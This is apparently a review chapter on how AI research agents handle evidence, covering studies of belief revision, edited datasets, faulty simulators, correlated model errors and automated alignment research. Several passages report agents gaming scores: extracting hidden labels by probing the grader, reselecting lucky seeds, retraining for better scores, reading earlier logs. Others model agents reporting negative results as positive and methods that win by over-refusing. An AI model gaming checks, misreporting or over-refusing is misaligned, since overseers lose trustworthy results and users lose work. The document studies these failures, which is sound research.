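The largest study of this kind is by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four domains, the agent must follow a known procedure: molecular simulation, building surface models for catalysis, predicting material properties with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. In a fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, the agent must search many possible routes. In the other three, it must infer something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout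 of a circuit.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and next action as a single text. The other scaffold uses structured tool calls.

The team then analysed the reasoning in 626 of the ReAct trajectories:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trajectory in overlapping stretches of 20 messages. It labelled steps as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, commitment or final answer, and supported each label with a quotation.
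2. In a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps, for example from a result to a hypothesis it contradicts, or from a hypothesis to its revised version.
3. A program searched these diagrams for set patterns. A result with no arrow leading to any later step, for instance, counted as unused evidence.

| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
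| It left evidence unused | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its best candidate, an isopropyl ester, and saw that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, whereas the measured signal came from three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but still gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

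### What the percentages include

The 68% is the share of trajectories with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files. Unused evidence was most common in the domains with a known procedure (82%) and least common where the agent had to find something hidden (60%). An agent can safely ignore a message that a file has been saved, but some of the unused evidence mattered. In another attempt to identify a molecule, the agent obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the correct one, then guessed structures one by one without using the list.

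The labelling may also have missed some links. The prompt instructed the labelling model to leave out an arrow if it was uncertain, and because the model read 20 messages at a time, it could miss the link between a result and the agent's much later use of it. Both would make the agent appear to have used the evidence less than it did.

Three experts reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels for 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of them, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This suggests that the labels and arrows the model produced are mostly accurate, but missing arrows are harder to notice than wrong ones. The model was also one of the three being tested.

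The 71% includes agents whose first hypothesis was correct, which had no reason to revise it. The 26% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent met contrary evidence. The rates for each model help:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
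| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Left evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |

If an agent met contrary evidence and did nothing about it, its trajectory should appear in the second row. That row never exceeds 24%, so most of the trajectories without a revision had no labelled contradiction to respond to. The result is therefore less damning than "beliefs never updated in 71%" suggests, although agents still left contradictions unresolved in almost a quarter of the trajectories for two of the models. (A passage in the paper's appendix gives much lower revision rates, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. The rates in the table fit the overall 26%.)

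All three models are old by late 2026. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not reason differently, but Claude, the best performer, revised after contrary evidence three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models may revise even more often. Claude also left evidence unused most often, perhaps because it made more tool calls and so had more results to use.

### What the scaffold and a head start changed

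The choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in agents' success on their tasks, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But the two scaffolds were variants of the same basic loop, without a planner, a critic or a second agent. All the labelled trajectories came from ReAct, so the study also does not compare belief revision between scaffolds. This evidence is too limited to support the claim that better scaffolds cannot repair the reasoning.

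In another experiment, the team gave agents part of an earlier trajectory:

1. They ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed trajectories, using tasks that the agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time.
2. They started a new run with part of a saved trajectory already in the agent's history. This was either the first one or two steps, or everything except the last one or two.
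3. They repeated the saved tool calls, so that the simulated laboratory was in the right state, and let the agent continue.

In the machine-learning tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate, and giving it steps from a failed run did little harm. When the agent had to identify a molecule or ions, its success rate rose only when it received nearly all of a successful run, by which point little of the problem may have remained. Receiving nearly all of a failed run reduced the rate to 12% or less.

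This suggests that agents rarely recover from mistakes already in their history. But the agents identifying ions had a limited sample to test, and repeating a failed trajectory used some of it up, so the low success rate may not be entirely due to their reasoning. The experiment also measured success, which is only indirect evidence of whether agents revised their beliefs.

### Editing the evidence

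Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, changed the data and left the question alone. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in each cell. For every question, they fixed in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. They then made three edited versions of the data:

- **Harmless edit:** They shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the donors. The data still supported the original answer.
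- **Withdrawn evidence:** They removed what the agent needed to decide, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- **Reversed evidence:** They made the data support another option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. Agents had no web access and started every run afresh. Each agent attempted every version three times, except Biomni, a biomedical agent, which attempted each version once.

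| Agent | Correct with original data | Correct without data | Same answer after harmless edit | Reported that withdrawn data could not support an answer | Followed reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 98% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 94% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 98% | 31% | 65% |
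| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 94% | 37% | 63% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 94% | 28% | 67% |

The three Claude models in Claude Code gave the same answer an average of 98% of the time after a harmless edit, the same rate as when they ran twice on the original data. Random variation alone therefore does not explain the larger changes after the other edits.

When the evidence was missing, the agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not support an answer, and in 84% of those runs they still chose the original answer. When the evidence pointed the other way, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

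Zhang and Li also calculated how often an agent was right on the original data, reacted to the withdrawal and followed the reversal. The Claude models did all three in only 41% of cases, although they answered 95% of the original questions correctly.

One question was which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells" in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells, which line blood vessels. After the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When they instead swapped PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, only 5 of 16 runs switched to PAX7.

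### When keeping the answer is rational

The agents that kept PECAM1 had good reason to do so. If a dataset appears to show that a muscle gene marks blood vessels, a mix-up in the labels is more likely than an error in decades of biology, and in this case the researchers had mixed up the labels themselves. The question also asked which marker the original study had used, and editing the data doesn't change the answer to that question.

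An agent can also have good reason to keep its original answer after evidence is withdrawn. For example, it can choose PECAM1 by elimination if it recognises the other three genes as markers of other cells. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, agents in Claude Code chose the original answer less than half as often after a withdrawal, and their accuracy on the original data did not change. The forced choice therefore partly explains many of the failures to respond to missing evidence.

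The defence is incomplete, because most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict with known biology. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, agents followed it only slightly more often (67%).

To separate prior knowledge from skill at analysis, the researchers took the ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the question. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough, but when they could see the gene names, they often favoured what they already knew over the result. The codes also removed legitimate reasons to suspect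 a label swap, so the rise does not measure irrational stubbornness alone.

Each agent had to record whether the data supported its answer. After a reversal, runs that followed the data reported full support 84% of the time, while runs that kept the original answer did so 13% of the time. A reader therefore has reason to recheck a confident conclusion if the agent recorded only partial support for it.

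An LLM judge may not help much without the right instructions. Given the original answer key and the usual grading prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always scored a run that followed the reversed data lower than one that ignored them. When prompted to judge whether the answer rested on the evidence, it usually scored the run that followed the data higher.

The study covers 18 questions, each of which a single statistic can answer, and the agents analysed other people's data, so it does not show how often agents ignore the results of experiments they designed themselves. In Eulig's particle experiment, all five Claude agents rejected a planted false claim after testing it.

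### Familiar laws and altered ones

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) avoided the problem of suspicious data by inventing universes. The data follow a textbook law in a "famous" universe and a slightly different law in its "twin". For instance, gravity weakens with the square of distance in the famous universe and with distance to the power 2.3 in the twin. The twin's data are correct, so an agent that reports the textbook law is wrong about that universe.

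A Claude Code agent received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to find the law. Chauhan then tested separately whether the reported law predicted new data to within a fixed error and whether it had the right form.

| Twin universe | Textbook law | Altered law | Predicted new data | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Power 2 of distance | Power 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
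| Drag | Power 1 of speed | Power 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | Power 1 of displacement | Power 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Depends on the sine of the angle | Adds a correction for large angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two further types | Still under audit | Still under audit | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The gravity results show that an agent can depart from even a very famous law. One agent noticed that the orbit slowly rotated, which an inverse-square force does not cause, and estimated the power at 2.30. Most agents that found the right power still failed the prediction test, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits.

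In one universe with drag, an agent fitted its data and found that drag grew with speed to the power of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. The agent still reported linear drag because it was simpler. The linear law passed the prediction test because moving objects slow down in much the same way under either law. An agent can therefore predict accurately and keep a wrong belief if the test does not distinguish between the competing explanations.

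These figures cannot show how much familiarity with a law hurts performance, because too few control trials had been graded. Chauhan planned 60 trials, half of them controls in famous universes, but had graded only 22, including two controls. Both controls succeeded, and Chauhan does not claim that prior knowledge had an effect. Chauhan also had not finished checking whether each dataset contained enough information to identify the altered law. The spring agents may therefore have kept the textbook law despite evidence against it, or their data may not have been good enough to reject it.

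*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) provides further evidence that agents can find unfamiliar laws. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at the British research funding agency ARIA, built five virtual worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. Their agent, Albert, chose its own experiments for up to 24 hours. With GPT-5.5, it found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the rules in a world of cause and effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every cause-and-effect rule but only two chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

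Some of these scores are generous because each is the best of three attempts and Albert lost no points for adding false rules. An agent that reported three true rules and two familiar but false ones would score the same as one that reported only the true ones. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents can discover new rules than that they give up old ones.

### No hypothesis above 0.7 was overturned

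A scaffold can also require an agent to state its beliefs as it works. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a scaffold that keeps a permanent record of every hypothesis. The agent gives each new hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It may call a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2.

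They tested the scaffold with GPT-5.5 on three questions about materials. For each, the agent proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses to explain which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds. The probabilities it assigned to many of them crossed 0.5 in one direction or the other. One hypothesis about the effect of ion size rose from 0.45 to 0.83, while a plausible textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported.

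Those hypotheses may have been true. Hypotheses that combined earlier ones had the highest starting probabilities, averaging 0.81, compared with 0.35 for completely new ideas. The scaffold allowed the agent to combine hypotheses only if they already had evidence or a verdict, so the high starting probabilities were based partly on earlier tests. The final rule for each question also correctly predicted the structures of compounds that the agent had not examined when it formed the rule.

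An unbroken record is not very surprising in such a small sample. If ten independent hypotheses each have an 80% chance of being true, all ten are true about 11% of the time. A high starting probability should also be harder to overturn. To move a hypothesis from 0.81 to 0.2, the evidence has to be about 17 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. If the hypothesis starts at 0.35, a factor of about two is enough.

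But the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured rigorously enough. It chose the tests, decided how far each result should change the probability, and declared its own computational evidence trustworthy. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations. An outsider could separate them by giving the agent a few plausible hypotheses that are false in the computer model and checking whether it finds the evidence against them. An independent reviewer could also choose the tests for any hypothesis with a probability above 0.7.

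Recorded probabilities make it much easier to see when an agent revises its beliefs. An agent with the same model and a planning scaffold spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never stated a change in probability. Its beliefs may still have changed, since nothing required it to state them. An agent may also record a probability without reasoning with it, but the recorded number gives the reader a definite claim to compare with the evidence.

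### When the wrong belief is about the equipment

An agent also has beliefs about its tools. If it trusts a faulty simulator, it can revise its hypotheses carefully after every experiment and still reach a wrong conclusion. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested for this with some of the newest models.

The agent had to measure how a material conducts, stores and loses heat. It received data from one heating experiment, could design up to four more, and could fit a simulator to the results. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacked some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample or a conductivity that changes with temperature. For each property, the agent reported a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. If its confidence was well judged, about 95% of these ranges should contain the true value.

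| Model | True value inside the range, default setting | True value inside the range, highest reasoning setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

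The two best models succeeded by designing experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered, not by giving wider ranges. In one practice task, conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant. GPT-6 Astra heated the sample gently and reported 0.70, the true value at room temperature, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the sample strongly every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. A straight line through two of its own fits gives 0.71 at zero heating, so it already had the results it needed to find the answer.

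Agents also found flaws without fully correcting for them, as they did in their self-reviews. At the default setting, Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of the runs, but its ranges in those runs contained the true value only 77% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time when it had not named the missing physics, because the fault affected its experiments less.

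Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges had no effect. Telling them to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate brought their estimates closer to the truth, but their ranges also narrowed and so contained the true value hardly more often. Increasing the amount of reasoning helped much more. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus named the missing physics in 93% of runs, though it wrote about 20 times as much text. The older and open-weight models the team retested did not clearly improve.

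As in the drag universe, agents could make correct predictions and still reach the wrong conclusion. At the default setting, GPT-6 Astra and all the current Claude models predicted a further measurement correctly in every task with missing physics, including those where they were wrong about the material. Readers therefore need to check whether the agent ran an experiment that would have exposed a fault in its tools.

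The results are strong evidence that the weak belief revision in Ríos-García and colleagues' trajectories is not a fixed property of language models. With the same tools and instructions, some current models corrected for a faulty simulator at their default settings, and others did so when they had more time to reason. However, the results come from one type of measurement and include no human comparison.

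### Trying it on a single report

A reader with the result files can adapt Zhang and Li's method to one important conclusion, such as "method A is more accurate than method B":

1. Copy the files and swap the labels of the two methods. Recalculate the comparison to confirm that the copy now favours B.
2. Replace both names with neutral codes in one pair of files, and keep the real names in another pair.
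3. Remove the old report, notes and logs. In one of Zhang and Li's early tests, an agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. ARIA's agents also tried to read the logs of earlier attempts.
4. Ask fresh agents to interpret each version several times, and let them answer that the data are insufficient.

If the conclusion follows the swap under both sets of names, the data determine it. If it follows the swap only under the codes, the agent's expectations about the methods are affecting its interpretation, and the reader should check whether it gives a good reason for distrusting the data. If it does not follow the swap even under the codes, the agent is probably misreading the files. This tests only the interpretation step, not whether the original agent chose experiments that could have proved it wrong.

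## When repeated experiments correct a false belief and when they entrench it

Research agents can run hundreds of experiments, so an agent that misreads one result has many chances to correct the mistake. But agents do not always revise a belief when a result contradicts it, and if they misreport enough of their negative results, each further experiment strengthens the false belief.

### A model of misreporting

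This model uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. An agent repeatedly tests a hypothesis that is false. A test comes out positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result is therefore four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, and a negative result is four times as likely if it is false. Under Bayes' rule in odds form, a reader who trusts the reports multiplies the odds by 4 for each positive report and divides them by 4 for each negative one:

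new odds = old odds × 4^(positive reports − negative reports)

The reader starts out 90% confident in the hypothesis, which is odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Because the hypothesis is false, ten experiments typically give two positive results and eight negative ones. If the agent reports these results honestly, the odds fall to 9 × 4^(2 − 8), or about 0.002, and the reader becomes 99.8% sure that the hypothesis is false.

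Now suppose the agent reports a share r of its negative results as positive, whether through carelessness or dishonesty. At r = 0.5, it misreports four of the eight negative results, so the reader sees six positives and four negatives. The odds rise to 9 × 4^(6 − 4) = 144, and the reader's confidence rises from 90% to 99.3%, although eight of the ten experiments went against the hypothesis.

The odds stay where they are if half the reports are positive:

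0.2 + 0.8r = 0.5, so r = 0.375

Repetition tends to correct the belief below this turning point, but above it repetition tends to entrench the belief, and more experiments make entrenchment more likely. At r = 0.5, the reader ends up more confident in the belief than before 63% of the time after ten experiments and 97% after a hundred.

| Share of negatives reported as positive (r) | Typical reports from ten experiments | Final odds if the reader trusts the reports | Final odds if the reader knows r |
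|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 positive, 8 negative | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 4 positive, 6 negative | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.375 | 5 positive, 5 negative | 9 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 6 positive, 4 negative | 144 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 8 positive, 2 negative | about 37,000 | 2.2 |

A reader who knows r still learns from the same reports. A negative report keeps its full weight, because this agent never reports a positive result as negative. A positive report multiplies the odds by less than 4:

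(0.8 + 0.2r) / (0.2 + 0.8r)

At r = 0.5 the factor is 1.5. Six positive and four negative reports then bring the odds to 9 × 1.5⁶ × (1/4)⁴, or about 0.40, which is 29% confidence. The reader's belief still moves toward the truth, but more slowly than it would with honest reports. Checking a sample of an agent's reports against its result files therefore helps even if it corrects only a few of them, because it lets the reader estimate r.

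### How far the model applies

The model assumes that the tests are independent and equally strong, that r stays constant, and that the agent reports every experiment. The turning point depends on these assumptions. If the test is weak, with a positive result 60% of the time for a true hypothesis and 40% for a false one, the turning point drops to r = 0.17. An agent whose small experiments are this weak can therefore entrench a false belief by misreporting about one negative result in six.

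Leaving out negative results does less damage than reporting them as positive. In the original example, an agent would have to drop 75% of its negative results before the reader stopped learning. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) models the same problem in human science, where journals tend to prefer positive findings. It finds that false claims can often become accepted as fact unless researchers publish enough of their negative results, and that p-hacking makes this worse.

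Misreading may also become more common as confidence grows. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who misinterpret new information as support for what they already believe. Such a person can become almost certain of a false hypothesis even after receiving infinite information.

None of the studies covered so far measures r for research agents. The vision models that mistook failed calibration experiments for successes were reading other people's plots rather than results of their own, and Fei and colleagues' figure for concealed negative results counts trajectories rather than individual negative results.

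The 936 agent-written studies give a rough upper limit on how often their agents reported negative results as positive. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents reported at most 22.6% of their negative results as positive, unless they also reported some positive results as negative. That limit is below the turning point of 0.375 but above the turning point of 0.17 for a weak test. It may not hold for other agents, because these agents received equal credit for negative results and many agents do not.

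### Why more copies add less than they seem to

Running more copies of an agent could correct a mistake only if some copies don't make it. Suppose ten copies read the same ambiguous log and all call it positive. If every copy would misread that log in the same way, the last nine reports add no evidence, and the odds should rise by a factor of four at most. A reader who treats the ten reports as independent would instead multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

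When each copy of an agent collects new data, the copies are unlikely to all be misled by chance, but they can still misread their data in the same way. In Eulig's particle experiment, three of the five Claude agents given an open-ended prompt measured early light in the same misleading way, even though each had its own simulated data.

A much larger experiment also found that agents with the same data differ in only a few ways. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of stock-market data and six questions, such as how trading volume had changed. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points per year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that used the same measure, that range was at most 0.25 points. For this question, the 150 reports therefore contained little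 more information than two, one for each measure.

The agents in Gao and Xiao's study reached different answers, and their choices were mostly ones that human researchers also make. But they covered a narrower range of methods than the human teams in an earlier study with the same design. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of answers. That spread shrank sharply only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, and Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

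### What agreement between different models is worth

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. A standard formula converts the average correlation between models' errors into an equivalent number of independent models:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

In this formula, n is the number of models and c is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested LLM judges on choosing the better of two responses.

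| Judges | Number | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

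In Kohli's test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, all nine would almost never give the same wrong answer. More elaborate voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

The closest case to copies of one agent is a pair of judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge would.

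The equivalent number measures independence, not accuracy. The three leading models shared more of their errors than the small models did, but they made far fewer errors. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. A poor model is therefore not a good second reviewer just because its mistakes are different.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models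 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is loose. Discussion between copies of a model can also produce false agreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), such groups reached almost complete agreement on the answer to a disguised version of a well-known puzzle, but most of them chose a wrong answer.

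Agreement can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) presents consensus between different models as a way to select correct answers, with the decisive condition that they make different errors. These studies used questions with short answers, so nobody knows how strongly research agents' errors correlate when they read their own logs. Until someone measures this, a reader who wants a second model's opinion can first give both models a few experiments with known outcomes, including failures, and check whether they misread the same ones.

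### Nine agents and one score

An outside score comes from a test run by software that the agent cannot change, so the agent cannot misread a failure as a success at that step. Comparing the score with the agent's write-up can also reveal overstated claims, as it did in Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

In April 2026, researchers working with Anthropic published a test of how far agents get with such a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A small, weak model labels examples, and the agents have to use these unreliable labels to train a stronger model. The setup imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

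gap recovered = (trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

The models had to judge which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The gain is large, but the researchers were tuning known methods, so their result does not show how well people would do if they spent the same effort inventing new ones.

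The nine copies of the agent worked in separate environments without the correct test labels and submitted predictions to a remote server. They shared their findings and code. When the researchers did not assign them different directions, the copies soon concentrated on a few kinds of method, so together they explored fewer than nine times as many ideas as one copy would have.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

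- **Shortcuts in the data:** In the maths task, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. It could use this instead of the weak model's labels.
- **Lucky seeds:** An agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation.
- **Extracting labels:** An agent changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
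- **Running the code:** When the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program, bypassing both models.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each repair. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat higher than the method would get on new chat data.

### Where the gains transferred

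Wen and colleagues next applied two of the methods to maths and programming tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in programming. The other, which relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, worked in maths but failed in programming, where those guesses were much worse.

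Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder says they tested the best method, but Wen and colleagues name a different one, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. They suspect that their way of asking the production model for its preferences was too simple. This one inconclusive attempt does not show that the methods fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they work there.

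### Ten failures and a hidden test

In August 2026, a follow-up study used a much better-protected score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each one for up to 48 hours:

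1. An agent proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it, without results. The scaffold stores this text so that the agent cannot adjust the explanation later.
2. One monitor checks the code for forbidden data or help from a larger model. Another rejects the method if the code differs from the paper.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program tests the model on three to five benchmarks, and on three more that measure general ability. The agent sees the scores but never the test questions.
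5. The program also runs a further benchmark that the agents know nothing about.

For each behaviour, the score combines the improvements across benchmarks, and a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. On the hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which one model holds adversarial conversations with another. This is strong evidence that agents can find methods that work beyond the tests they optimise. However, a Claude model ran and graded the audits, so it may share some blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

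For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

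Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Better protection probably contributed to the difference from the April study, though the monitor may have missed some attempts.

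The claim that the methods preserve general ability is weaker. Anthropic's summary says the fixes do not degrade capabilities, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods passed the check because its samples are too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The people summarising the agents' work made the common mistake of treating a non-significant loss as no loss.

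### What an outside score leaves uncorrected

An outside score can correct a belief about whether a method works on a particular test. It helps less with ideas the agent has already rejected. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. To claim a record, an agent had to repeat the training with eight fixed random seeds, and a program the agent could not change checked the average. An agent would pass this check by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts.

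The check prevented false claims of success, but no program checked the failures. Weaker models took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models revisited old negative results. Claude Opus 5 retested a setting after changing the rest of its method and set a new record with it. Kimi K3 removed two components that had contributed to an earlier record once they no longer helped.

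Agents also corrected a mistake in their instructions, where Prime Intellect had slightly overestimated the random variation. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best. This is good evidence that current agents can use experiments to correct both their own conclusions and what people tell them.

A score on one benchmark also does not show whether a method works elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise methods on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark that the agents had not seen, and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. More experiments on the first benchmark would have strengthened the agents' belief in a method that did not generalise.

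Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean safer behaviour. For two of the behaviours, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's rank by benchmark score | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
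| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Four methods per behaviour are too few to establish a general rule, but a reader has little reason to prefer the winner to an average method based on its score alone.

Sometimes the score rewards the wrong behaviour, as when a model looks safer because it refuses more requests, including harmless ones. In a run that addressed ten behaviours at once on a larger model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the researchers' check for excessive refusals. The best method that passed scored 21.6. The researchers had foreseen this problem and measured it separately. Without that check, the agents would have had growing evidence that refusing more was the right approach.

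The same limit applies to mathematical proofs, which can be put through the strictest outside check. A proof assistant is software that verifies every step of a formal proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a formal version of their Navier–Stokes proof within 17 hours of finding it. Reviewers still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the mathematical claim.

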